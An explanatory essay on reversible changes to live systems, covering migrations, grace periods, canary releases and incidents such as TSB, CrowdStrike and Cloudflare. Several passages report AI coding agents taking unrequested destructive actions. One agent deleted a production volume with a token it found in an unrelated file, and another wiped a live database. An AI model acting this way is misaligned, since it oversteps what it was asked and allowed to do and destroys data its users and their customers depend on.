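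A customer learned of this difference on 13 April. *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a post by antjanlaban on Railway's support forum, reports that two volumes attached at the same location had stopped the database from starting. To resolve the conflict, the customer deleted one through the API, but it was the one with the live data. A Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour period applied only to the dashboard. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* did warn that the request would "permanently delete the volume and all its data".

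Eleven days later, an AI agent sent the same kind of request and deleted data belonging to PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, before anyone had recovered the data.

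By Crane's account, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found mismatched login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume. It searched for an API token, a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage internet domain names and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent used it to delete the production volume, which held the customers' live data, in a single request. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

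The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The payment company Stripe was still billing some newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published its answer. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and had not checked. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the model wrote it afterwards in reply to an accusing question. The agent also cited a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking changes to code, so taken literally, the rule didn't cover deleting a volume. Crane concluded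 that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that the API and its tokens have to enforce the limits.

### Where the accounts differ

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab agreed with Crane about the request, the token and the missing delay, but disagreed about what the token system allowed. Crane wrote that customers couldn't restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab wrote that they could restrict one to a single project and environment, but that the page for creating tokens made it too easy to choose one with access to the whole account. A token restricted to the test environment would have stopped this deletion. But Crane's complaint about operations holds for ordinary tokens, because the only option on Abdelwahab's list with detailed permissions was a login system for third-party apps.

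Crane and Abdelwahab also disagreed about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored them on the volume itself, so the deletion destroyed both. Abdelwahab said that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. According to Crane, Railway couldn't tell him for more than 30 hours whether recovery was possible.

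Press reports disagree about how long the recovery took and how much it recovered. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026, ABC News) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper also gave 30 minutes, counted from when he connected with Crane. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports two days. The reports probably count from different starting points. In Crane's first account, Cooper replied on X to a message that Crane had sent within ten minutes of the deletion, so the 30 minutes must run from some later contact.

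heise online's *AI agent deletes data* describes PocketOS running on the old backup, and Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports the latest three months of data as permanently lost. Later accounts contradict the claim of permanent loss. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all of it back.

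Cooper told ABC News that the agent had used a "legacy endpoint", an old part of the API that lacked the delay. The gap was less obscure than this suggests, because Railway's documentation covered the request and an employee had explained its effect to the customer who lost data on 13 April.

Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to volume deletions through the API, announcing the change on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). Abdelwahab reported that the company had also delayed the deletion of backups. Either change would probably have spared PocketOS most of the disruption. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample time to restore the volume. The agent would still have made the mistake, but its request alone would not have made the loss permanent.

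Even after that, the delay may not have covered every route to deletion. Railway (2026) had announced on 3 April that its command-line tool would wait 48 hours before deleting a project. whoszsubham's *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (2026) describes the deletion of a live project with that tool on 18 June, during a cleanup of empty duplicates. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the command line or the API were immediate and that only the dashboard had a grace period, which contradicts both announcements. The employee may have relied on outdated information, but also found the volume marked as deleted and could not restore it, which suggests the delay had not worked in this case.

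### Compensations that fail

Compensations can fail because they depend on other services. A hotel's booking system may be down when the cancellation arrives, or a warehouse may have already shipped the goods. Microsoft advises designers to record progress after each compensation, so that a program can resume after a crash, and to make each one idempotent, so that it can safely run again. If repeated attempts fail, the program should set the request aside and alert a person with the details.

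In a large system, this happens often enough that someone needs to be on duty. Suppose a travel site handles 10,000 bookings a day, a tenth of them fail, and each failure requires two cancellations. If one cancellation in 1,000 fails permanently, two customers a day are left with a booking they don't want until an employee sorts it out.

A compensation can also arrive too early. Suppose the site requests a charge, gets no reply and asks for a refund. If the network has delayed the first request, the payment service finds nothing to refund, and the charge goes through a minute later. The service can prevent this by recording the charge's idempotency key as cancelled and refusing any later request that carries it.

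### Compensations nobody wrote

A database rolls back a transaction automatically from its log, but Richardson stresses that programmers have to write the undo logic for a saga themselves. They can do this for steps they foresee, but an agent may choose its steps as it goes. PocketOS had no procedure for reversing the deletion of a live volume because nobody had planned to delete one.

Even a well-designed grace period covers only certain operations. Railway's customers can lose the same data in several ways:

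| Action | Protection |
|---|---|
| Delete the volume in the dashboard | 48 hours to restore it |
| Delete the volume through the API | None until late April 2026; 48 hours since then, by Railway's announcement |
| Wipe the volume but keep it | None, and the wipe also deletes its backups |
| Delete the tables inside the database | None, unless the customer has set up backups |

The last case comes from *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, in which the customer docrocket-mad reports that a command inside the database had destroyed an education company's bookings and financial records. The customer cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same help. The answer was that Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a volume, but here the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command. The customer had copied the database's files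 and was trying to reconstruct the records from the database's log.

muckenhammer-create's *Production Data Loss* (2026) concerns a volume that a customer had replaced. The answer depended on how. If the customer had deleted the old volume, an email with a restoration link should have arrived. If the customer had wiped it, there was no way back.

For these cases a customer needs a copy that the same mistake can't destroy. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends regularly exporting the database to storage outside the project, because only such copies survive the deletion of the project or volume. Railway also offers a service that can restore a database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks, but not to a time before the customer turned the service on. The guide also says customers shouldn't trust a backup until they have restored one as a test.

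### Grace periods that end before anyone looks

A grace period helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. In the forum post *Deleted data*, willykleitinho describes taking a few months off from some small projects and forgetting that Railway would delete two volumes on a set date. The post came a day late, and the reply was that the date was "a hard cutoff".

Noticing in time may not be enough. In pig113-collab's *Database lost*, a customer asked for help before the 48 hours were up. An employee replied that recovery might be possible and asked whether the period was still running. The customer confirmed that it was, but the staff did not reply again before it ended. The dashboard had a "Rollback" button, but another user explained that it restored only the program, not its data.

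A weekend can take up much of a short grace period. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday and the grace period is 48 hours, the data is permanently lost at 5 p.m. on Sunday, 16 hours before the office opens at 9 a.m. on Monday. Stopping the agent before then won't save the data unless someone also cancels the deletion.

The right length for the period depends on how soon people would miss the data. PocketOS's customers needed their bookings the next morning. Nobody would miss the shop's old customer table, because the website no longer uses it. The shop might not notice a mangled address until a parcel comes back weeks later, so a 48-hour period would protect it from deleting the wrong thing but hardly at all from a faulty conversion.

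## How can a live database be changed without one irreversible step?

An expand-contract migration replaces an old form of data with a new one over days or weeks, keeping the old form in use while people check the new one for mistakes. As Hodgson (2023) explains, engineers first expand the system to support both forms, then contract it by removing the old form once every part supports the new one. Programmers also call the method parallel change, an idea that Packt's *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)* traces to a 2010 talk by Joshua Kerievsky.

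In the first section, the shop's agent copied 40,000 customer records into a new table and deleted the old one. It could instead add street, town and postcode columns to the existing table and keep the old address line.

### Seven stages

| Stage | How to go back | What going back loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add three empty columns | Drop them | Nothing |
| 2. Save every new or changed address in both forms | Stop filling the new columns | Nothing |
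| 3. Copy the older addresses into the new columns | Empty the new columns | Nothing |
| 4. Compare the two forms | There is nothing to undo | Nothing |
| 5. Make the website read the new columns | Make it read the old one again | Anything that customers have entered since and the old line can't hold |
| 6. Stop writing to the old column | Rebuild the old line for every address that has changed since | The same, plus the work of rebuilding |
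| 7. Drop the old column | Restore it from a backup, if there is one | Without a backup, any text that the conversion mangled |

Double writing has to start before the copying. Otherwise, the shop would miss every address that a customer changed after the copying but before double writing began. Even then, the copying program might read "12 Mill Lane", pause while the customer changes it to "9 High Street", and then put the outdated address in the new columns. The shop can prevent this by reading and writing each row in one transaction that locks the row.

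Both forms are in the same row here, so a single transaction can also update them together. If they were in separate databases, a crash between the two writes could leave them inconsistent, and the shop would need two-phase commit or an outbox.

The comparison in stage 4 joins the three new fields and checks the result against the old line. This catches missing or garbled text but not text in the wrong field, because "12 Mill Lane Ashby" looks the same whether "Ashby" came from the town field or the street field. The shop could catch misplaced text by checking every town against a list of real towns.

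*Migrating bajillions of database records at Stripe* (Heaton, 2015) describes almost the same sequence at a payments company. Stripe wanted to move its merchants' legal details, such as business names and tax numbers, into a separate table while the merchants kept trading. Its engineers wrote to both places for a few days and checked that they matched, then copied the older records and checked again. They put the switch to the new table behind a feature flag, a setting they could reverse instantly. For several more days, the system read from the new table and still wrote to both. After that, the engineers stopped the old writes and dropped the old columns in one step.

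### When the old form can no longer hold the data

The change may become irreversible before the old column is dropped. Until stage 5, customers type their address on one line and the program splits it into three fields. From stage 5 on, they fill in three boxes and the program joins the entries for the old column, so going back works only while that column can hold whatever customers enter.

Suppose the new website also lets customers save a second address for delivery, and 30 do so each day. The old column has room for only one address. Going back to the old column on the first evening would lose 30 delivery addresses, which the shop could ask for again by phone. After a week it would lose 210, and at some point the shop would rather repair the new form than go back, even if the old column is still there and up to date. The shop can postpone this problem by not offering second addresses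 until it trusts the new columns.

*Revertible migrations*, part of the manual for Vitess, a system that runs large MySQL databases, gives the example of changing a column from "int" to "bigint", which holds larger numbers. An "int" column can't hold a number above 2,147,483,647, so Vitess can't reverse the change once someone stores one. Removing a rule that values must be unique can also prevent a reversal, as soon as someone stores a duplicate. Vitess can't determine in advance whether a reversal will succeed, because that depends on what users store in the meantime.

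In some cases engineers can calculate when they will no longer be able to return to the old column. If a company's order numbers have reached 2,140,000,000 and it takes a million orders a day, the numbers will become too large for the old column in about seven and a half days. Any fault in the new column found after that will have to be fixed without going back to the old one.

### Servers that run different versions

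The shop's website may run on several machines, and they won't all start double writing at once. A machine still running the old program would update the old line but not the new columns. The shop therefore has to wait to start copying until every machine runs the new program.

Google had this problem with F1, the database behind its advertising business. F1's hundreds of servers shared one store of data, and each kept its own copy of the schema, the description of the tables and columns. Engineers had no reliable list of running servers, so they couldn't switch them all to a new schema at once. Rae, Rollins and colleagues showed in *Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1* (2013) that adding or removing a table, column or index directly can corrupt the data under these conditions.

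An index is a separate list that lets a database find rows quickly, for example by postcode. Suppose one server has received a schema with a new postcode index and another has not:

1. The updated server adds a customer to the table and an entry to the index.
2. The other server deletes the customer. Its schema contains no index, so it leaves the entry behind.

A search that uses only the index will now return a deleted customer, and the stray entry will remain after both servers have the new schema. If the outdated server instead adds a customer, it makes no index entry, so searches by postcode will miss that customer.

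F1 avoids both faults by taking the index through two intermediate states. In the delete-only state, servers remove index entries when they need to but never create or read any. In the write-only state, they create and remove entries but still don't read them. Once every server is in the write-only state, a background job adds the missing entries for older rows, skipping any row that a user has changed since the job began. Only then do servers start to use the index. At most two neighbouring versions are live at any time, and each such pair is safe:

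| Versions live together | Why the data stay correct |
|---|---|
| No index, and delete-only | Neither kind of server creates entries |
| Delete-only, and write-only | Both kinds remove entries for deleted rows; some rows have no entry yet, but nobody reads the index |
| Write-only, and full use | Both kinds keep the entries up to date, and the background job has filled the gaps |

Skipping the delete-only state would put servers without the index alongside servers that write to it, which is how the stray entry arose.

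To keep a third version from going live, F1 gives each server a lease on its schema, typically for several minutes. A server that can't renew its lease shuts down, and the store rejects any write based on an expired schema. Engineers release at most one new version per lease period, so a change that needs no background job takes 10 to 20 minutes.

Rae and colleagues also proved that if moving from one schema to another is safe in this sense, so is moving back. F1 removes an index by going through the same states in reverse, erasing the index's entries before the last step. But the proof covers only consistency, and reversing a schema change doesn't restore erased data. The database can rebuild an index from the rows it describes, but a dropped address column would be empty when added again.

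### Delaying the switch, and reversing it

Some tools automate the copying and switching. GitHub's *gh-ost* (2016), a tool for MySQL, creates an empty copy of a table, the ghost table, changes its structure and gradually fills it from the original. Meanwhile, it reads the database's log and applies each new change to the ghost table. When the two tables match, it swaps them.

Until the swap, engineers can cancel the change by discarding the ghost table. They can also pause the work completely. Older tools didn't allow this because they relied on triggers, small routines attached to the live table that passed on each change, and removing the triggers halfway would have lost data. According to GitHub, killing MySQL's built-in method halfway was worse, leading to a long rollback or to corruption of the database's internal catalogue.

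The swap may come due at three in the morning, so an operator can set gh-ost to postpone it for as long as a particular file exists. The tool finishes the copying and keeps applying changes to the ghost table until the operator deletes the file the next day, when colleagues are around to deal with any trouble. GitHub also rehearsed thousands of migrations on copies of its databases, comparing the complete contents of both tables each time, before it used gh-ost on a live database.

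Some faults appear only after the swap, so waiting until office hours to do it doesn't help. The database company PlanetScale uses a feature of Vitess to keep the old table up to date after the swap. Guevara and Noach's *Behind the scenes* describes an engineer who drops the column of users' titles and finds that the website has stopped working. Because the old table still has the titles and has received every change since the swap, the tool can briefly hold incoming writes and swap the tables back. The website recovers the titles and keeps the users who signed up in the meantime, though those users have no title because the column didn't exist when they signed up.

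Vitess allows 24 hours for such a reversal, and only for the latest change to a table. Similarly, when a whole table is deleted, Vitess renames it instead of erasing it, and a reversal restores its old name. Like Railway's 48-hour grace period, the 24-hour limit is too short for the shop to discover most mangled addresses.

### One weekend at TSB

Over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, the British bank TSB moved 5.2 million customers to a new computer platform. TSB had split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but was still using Lloyds' platform, and could have stayed on it until 2024. According to Computer Weekly, TSB expected the move to save £160 million a year, so it had reason to hurry.

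The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) to TSB describes a "predominantly single migration event" that nobody could reverse. Customers then had trouble with the mobile app, internet and telephone banking, and all 550 branches were affected. Some problems lasted for months. The failure cost TSB £330 million, about two years of the savings it had hoped for. The authority also fined the bank £27 million, reduced to £18.9 million because it settled early.

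The data transfer itself succeeded, so a comparison of old and new records, like the shop's stage 4, would have found little wrong. The faults were in the new platform's configuration, capacity and code, and many showed only when large numbers of customers used it. Stage 5 is meant to catch faults like these while the old system is still available, but by the time TSB's customers tried the new platform, the bank could not return to the old one.

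Better testing might have found some of the faults first. The platform ran in two data centres at once, and TSB had planned to test both together. In the weeks before the move, its IT staff informally agreed to test only one, without recording the decision or telling the board. Configuration errors involving the two centres later cut off customers using the app and internet banking. The law firm Slaughter and May reviewed the failure for TSB, which published the firm's report in November 2019. According to the report, as quoted by Tech Monitor, the bank ran performance tests on equipment that already supported live services, which limited how demanding the tests could be.

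TSB also made commitments before the tests were complete. On 10 April its board approved a formal notice to Lloyds that committed the bank to leaving the old platform. The final test report arrived on the afternoon of 17 April, the day before the board met to consider a 972-page memo on whether to go ahead. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that TSB never intended to move before it was ready, but the bank had been working back from a target date.

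The review blamed the single-event approach as well as a platform and a supplier that weren't ready. ITPro's *TSB’s IT disaster pinned on ‘big bang’ approach to migration* reports that more than 70 suppliers and 1,400 people worked on the new system. TSB's Richard Meddings replied that the report didn't give the full picture.

Moving customers in groups would have been harder for TSB than adding columns is for a shop. TSB would have had to run both platforms for months and send every payment to the right one, and Lloyds owned the old platform. TSB did move a few services early, and some of them suffered outages. The authority found that these outages should have made the bank question whether its supplier was ready, but TSB treated them as dips in service that would pass as the platform matured.

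### A planning command that erased a live database

On 28 July 2026, an AI agent reportedly erased a live database before making any planned change. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) quotes from the developer's Reddit post, titled "and just like that Opus 5 ultracode wipes the entire database". The developer wrote that they had decided to try Anthropic's coding agent and lost everything "within 10 mins", although weaker models had worked on the same project without doing this. The agent, running Claude Opus 5, had permission to work directly on the live database, which was hosted by Supabase.

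The agent was repairing the database's schema with a tool called Prisma and ran "prisma migrate diff", a harmless-sounding command that finds the difference between two versions of a schema. To do this, older versions of Prisma could rebuild the schema from its recorded history in a "shadow database", a disposable database that Prisma empties at the start of each run without asking for confirmation. The agent gave the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

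All 22 tables were lost. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report based on the post, lists almost 130 records of software tools among the losses, along with users and reviews. Prisma rebuilt most of the tables as empty tables from its recorded history, but that history was out of date and lacked two tables, so those were not rebuilt. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content of this personal project from backups and other sources.

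Antipov writes that the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one. The published details fit equally well if the agent knew which database it was using but didn't know what the command did to a shadow database. Either way, an expand-contract plan would not have prevented the loss, because the loss happened during what looked like preparation.

*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), written for Prisma two days later, attributes such losses to tools rather than agents. Prisma's manual had warned users not to give the same address for both databases, but the design did not prevent it. Prisma 8 compares two written versions of the schema without connecting to any database. It also stores a version marker in each database and will not run a migration planned for a different version. Madden is promoting a product, but the first change removes the mechanism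 that erased this database. Madden concedes that no such tool can stop an agent that has the database's password from connecting directly and running any command.

The shop can limit this risk by granting permissions by stage. Only the first and last of its seven stages change the table's structure. For the copying and comparing in between, an agent needs permission to read and update rows but not to drop a table. The agent could still overwrite addresses by mistake, so the shop would need a backup.

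### What the extra stages cost

The shop's original conversion took two hours. If the shop waits three days after it starts double writing, another three after it moves the reads, and a week before it drops the old column, the work takes almost two weeks.

Saving everything twice also makes the system slower and the program harder to understand. At Stripe, saving a merchant's record also saved the new legal record behind the scenes. Heaton calls this the most awkward part of the project, and removing it took a separate round of searching and testing. Background copying can slow the system too. Over about ten weeks with 19 schema changes at Google, Rae and colleagues found that the median write took 179 milliseconds during a change and 107 at other times, an increase of 67 per cent. The median read slowed by only 3.5 per cent.

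Removing the old form is easy to put off because customers see no benefit from it. It can also be hard to establish that nobody still needs it. Stripe's engineers searched the whole program for uses of the old fields, but colleagues who hadn't heard about the migration might have been adding new ones. To find the rest, the engineers redirected each remaining use to the new table and logged it, and removed the redirection only after two to seven days with no log entries. A week without entries would not reveal a program that runs once a year. If the shop prints labels for a Christmas catalogue from the old address line and drops the column in June, it might not discover the problem until December.

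Leaving the old column in place indefinitely also has risks. If 40 customers a day change their address, the old column will hold 1,200 wrong addresses a month after the shop stops updating it, and a new employee who uses that column will send parcels to addresses those customers have left. If a customer asks the shop to erase an address, the shop may also clear the new fields but keep the copy in the old column.

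## How much harm does a gradual release prevent?

In stage 5 of the shop's migration, the website starts reading the new address columns for all 40,000 customers at once. A gradual release would give the change to a few customers first, so that a fault does little harm before someone notices it. The harm depends on exposure, which is the share of the system that the change has reached multiplied by the time until someone notices the fault. A faulty page that every customer gets for one hour has the same exposure as one that 1 per cent of customers get for 100 hours.

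### Canaries, flags and twin systems

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how the company releases new versions of its own software, several times a day, by canary release:

1. The team responsible for a program decides which measurements will count as success or failure, how quickly the release will spread, and what to do if it fails.
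2. The release system gives the new version to Cloudflare's employees.
3. It extends the version to growing percentages of customers, starting with those who pay nothing.
4. At each step it checks the measurements before going on. If they are outside the team's limits, it restores the old version without waiting for a person, and it can also alert the team.

People set the limits in advance and software applies them. In a smaller company, an engineer might watch a graph and decide at each step. Either way, going back is simple because the old version is still running for everyone else.

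A feature flag, like the one Stripe's engineers used in their migration, determines whether a program uses new code or old code. Engineers install a program that contains both, leave the flag off, and then turn it on for 1 per cent of users, 10 per cent, and so on. Whoever controls the flag decides when to continue, and can reverse the change in seconds because there is nothing to reinstall. But both sets of code have to keep working, and nobody tests all 1,024 combinations that ten independent flags allow.

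In a blue-green release, engineers build a complete second copy of the system with the new version (green) while the old one (blue) serves every user. If they are satisfied after testing green, they switch a router to send all traffic there. Blue stays on for a few hours or days in case they need to switch back. A fault in green reaches everyone immediately, but only until someone switches the router back. The company pays for twice as many machines while both copies are running.

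### How soon a fault shows

Suppose a website handles 100,000 requests a minute, and a new version has a fault that makes 1 request in 1,000 fail. A 1 per cent canary handles 1,000 requests a minute. If a fault hits a fraction *p* of requests, independently of one another, the chance that it shows at least once in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

After three minutes the canary has handled 3,000 requests, and the chance that at least one has failed is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95 per cent. The expected number of failures by then is about 3, compared with about 300 in a full release.

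The comparison flatters the canary a little, because a full release also produces evidence 100 times as fast. It would handle its first 3,000 requests in 1.8 seconds, with the same 3 failures. If someone could reverse it at that instant, the canary would have saved nothing. What it does save is the failures that occur while people or programs react. With *s* for the share of traffic on the new version, *r* for requests a minute and *t* for the minutes needed to react and go back,

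failed requests = p × (n + s × r × t).

With a reaction time of ten minutes:

| Share on the new version | Time to handle 3,000 requests | Failed requests in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 1% | 3 minutes | 13 |
| 10% | 18 seconds | 103 |
| 100% | 1.8 seconds | 1,003 |

Releasing to a 1 per cent canary first, instead of to everyone at once, prevents 990 failures and adds about three minutes' delay. Shrinking the canary to 0.1 per cent prevents only 9 more failures and adds another 27 minutes, which is worthwhile only if each failure does serious harm.

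### Telling a fault from ordinary errors

One failed request is weak evidence of a fault if some requests fail anyway. Suppose 2 in 1,000 fail under the old version, because of dropped connections, for example. A healthy canary would then average about 6 errors in 3,000 requests, and a faulty one about 9. A rule that stops the release at 9 errors would halt about 15 per cent of good releases by chance, and would still let through 46 per cent of the faulty ones.

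More requests help because the extra errors grow in proportion to *n*, while random variation grows only with its square root. To stop 95 per cent of faulty releases and only 1 per cent of good ones, the canary needs roughly

0.001n = 2.33 × √(0.002n) + 1.64 × √(0.003n),

where 2.33 and 1.64 are the usual statistical multipliers for error rates of 1 and 5 per cent. This gives *n* ≈ 38,000, so the canary has to run for 38 minutes instead of three. Some of Cloudflare's teams may prefer stricter limits, accepting more false alarms in return for catching faults sooner.

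Even 38 minutes is too short to detect some faults. A program that slowly uses up its memory might crash only after 12 hours. A fault that affects one request in a million would take 50 hours to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing in this canary. At full traffic, it would affect 144 requests a day.

Other faults depend on load. Suppose the site has 100 servers, each with 5 connections to a database that accepts 1,000 in all, and the new version opens 20 connections per server. With the new version on one server, the total is 515 and everything works, but on all 100 servers it would be 2,000, and the database would refuse half of them. Some faults don't change the error count. For example, if a new version puts the town in the street field, the page still loads normally.

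### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so a crash in it can bring down the whole machine. The company released new versions of the software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a second kind of update, which the company called Rapid Response Content, skipped these stages. It consisted of data files that described what new attacks looked like, so that the company could respond to new threats quickly.

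At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file containing a rule that compared 21 values. CrowdStrike's program supplied only 20, so when it tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of the total.

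The mismatch had been in the program since February, but the staged release of that version hadn't revealed it, because a canary can only reveal a fault that something triggers while the canary is running. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the earlier rules accepted any value in 21st place, so the program never had to read that value. Four of those rules had worked without trouble by the end of April.

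The July file would have been easy to catch because it crashed machines soon after they received it. The first group to receive it would still have had to be small. One per cent of the affected machines is 85,000, and a hundred machines in CrowdStrike's own offices would have revealed the same fault.

Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair the ones that had crashed. Microsoft published instructions for repairing those by hand. By 29 July, ten days later, the number of Windows machines in contact with CrowdStrike was back to about 99 per cent of its earlier level.

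CrowdStrike then introduced staged release for these files too. It now sends each file to a canary group and then to larger and larger groups, and waits after each step to collect measurements. Customers can also choose when and where to install the files. The company corrected the mismatch, and the program now checks the length of the list before reading from it.

### Cloudflare, November and December 2025

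Similarly, Cloudflare's canary system covered new software but not configuration (the settings and data files that the software reads). New configuration reached the whole network within seconds, which caused two large outages in three weeks.

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the first outage to a file that helps Cloudflare tell automated visitors from people. A program rebuilt this file from a database every five minutes and sent it to every machine. Engineers changed a permission in the database, which made the program's query return duplicate rows. The file grew past the 200 entries that the software reading it could accept, so the software crashed and most of the network's core traffic stopped. Engineers then sent out an older copy of the file, and that traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors.

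Engineers were applying the permission change gradually, to one part of the database after another, so each rebuild produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part answered the query. This did not limit the harm, because each file then went to the whole network at once. It also made the cause harder to find, because the network kept failing and recovering, which at first led the engineers to suspect an attack.

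On 5 December, Cloudflare was rushing to protect customers from a newly published weakness in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Engineers started a gradual release of a larger memory buffer and noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle it (Cloudflare, 2025). Since nobody needed the tool then, they turned it off with a kill switch, a flag for disabling something in an emergency. The switch used the instant configuration route. Nobody had applied a kill switch to the type of rule involved before, and doing so triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. Websites accounting for 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

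Cloudflare lost 28 per cent of its traffic for 25 minutes, equivalent to losing all of it for seven minutes. Automated alerts came three minutes after the change. If Cloudflare had first applied the change to a typical 1 per cent of its traffic and reversed it automatically when the alerts came, the loss would have been equivalent to about half a second. But the first group would have had to be typical, because the bug affected only customers who used an older version of the software and a particular set of rules. It would not have appeared in a group without such customers.

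The instant route had advantages. Attackers were about to exploit the React weakness, so speed mattered, and when Cloudflare reversed the December change, the correction spread in only a minute. A company could reasonably keep such a route for restoring settings that have already worked. The December engineers probably thought their change was equally safe, since turning off an unused tool sounds harmless, but the network had never run in that state before.

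Cloudflare (2026) announced on 1 May that it had finished closing the gap. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration in stages and reverses it automatically, and most internal changes no longer reach the network instantly. Software that receives an unreadable file now keeps using the last good one. Cloudflare estimates that November's fault would now affect at most a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

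### What going back leaves behind

Putting the old version back doesn't undo what the new one did. If a canary mangles the addresses of 1 per cent of the shop's customers, those 400 addresses stay wrong until somebody corrects them. Rolling back also can't recall a wrong email the canary sent to those customers, or undo the disclosure if it showed one customer another's address.

In these examples the canary keeps the damage to 1 per cent because each request harms only one customer. Other faults do all their damage at once. If an error page on the new version displays the database password, a single visitor may be enough to compromise it, and the shop has to change the password whether or not it rolls back the release. A canary server that handles 1 per cent of requests can also usually access the whole database, so one wrong command from it could empty a table for every customer.

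Cloudflare had a fault of this kind during work meant to make its changes safer. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new cleanup task that was supposed to remove blocks of internet addresses whose owners had asked Cloudflare to stop handling them. The task requested the blocks awaiting deletion but left the filter's value empty, so the server returned every customer's block and the task began deleting them.

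The release had finished at 17:46 UTC and the task first ran at 17:56, so a check in the first ten minutes would have found nothing wrong. Because the task worked through the blocks a few at a time, it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 when an engineer stopped it at 18:46. Stopping it protected the remaining blocks but didn't restore the withdrawn ones. Many customers could reactivate their own blocks from Cloudflare's dashboard. The task had also deleted the settings that connected about 300 blocks to Cloudflare's services, and engineers didn't finish restoring those settings until 23:03.

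Tuber and Trumic write that Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker that would halt any process that withdraws or deletes addresses too quickly or too broadly. The limit would apply however gradually the company released the program, so it would also cover a program that passed every stage and misbehaved later.

### Two versions, one database

In a blue-green release, the old system keeps running so that users can be switched back to it. The old and new systems usually share one database, because both need the latest orders. Switching back then changes which program uses the database but doesn't undo what the new one wrote there.

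Suppose green introduces a new order status, "part-shipped". If the shop switches back to blue after an hour, blue will find orders with a status it can't interpret, and may crash on them. If green has calculated prices wrongly, blue will charge customers those wrong amounts. Green can also do harm before the switch. If both versions run a nightly job that emails invoices, customers will get two copies of each. Renaming a database column for green would break blue while blue is still serving everyone, so the engineers have to do an expand-contract migration first.

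Separate databases avoid these problems but create another. If the shop takes 50 orders an hour and switches back after two hours, 100 orders are only in green's database. Someone has to copy them across, or the shop will have taken payment for goods it never sends.

Cloudflare's recovery in February was slow for a related reason. The company kept customers' chosen settings in the same database that directly controlled the live network, so engineers had no separate record of a working state and had to work from database snapshots. Cloudflare plans to separate the two so that it can return the network to an earlier state while it repairs the database.

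### Deleting first at Amazon

Engineers delete the old system last in a blue-green release, but an AI agent at Amazon reportedly started with the deletion. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 2026) cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let its coding agent Kiro change a system in mid-December 2025. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up in which the system ran, and customers couldn't use the system for 13 hours.

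If Kiro had built and tested the replacement first, the old environment could have kept serving customers during that work, and a failed build would not have affected them. Cloud services usually make this possible, because engineers can rent a second set of machines for a few hours. It isn't always possible, for example if both environments need the same unique name, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether it was possible here.

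Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. It blames a person's mistake in setting access permissions, which it says could have had the same result with any tool or with manual work. Its public reply described a brief interruption to one service in one of its 39 regions. The service was AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

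The newspaper's report of a second outage is also in dispute. Amazon replied that the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false. An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

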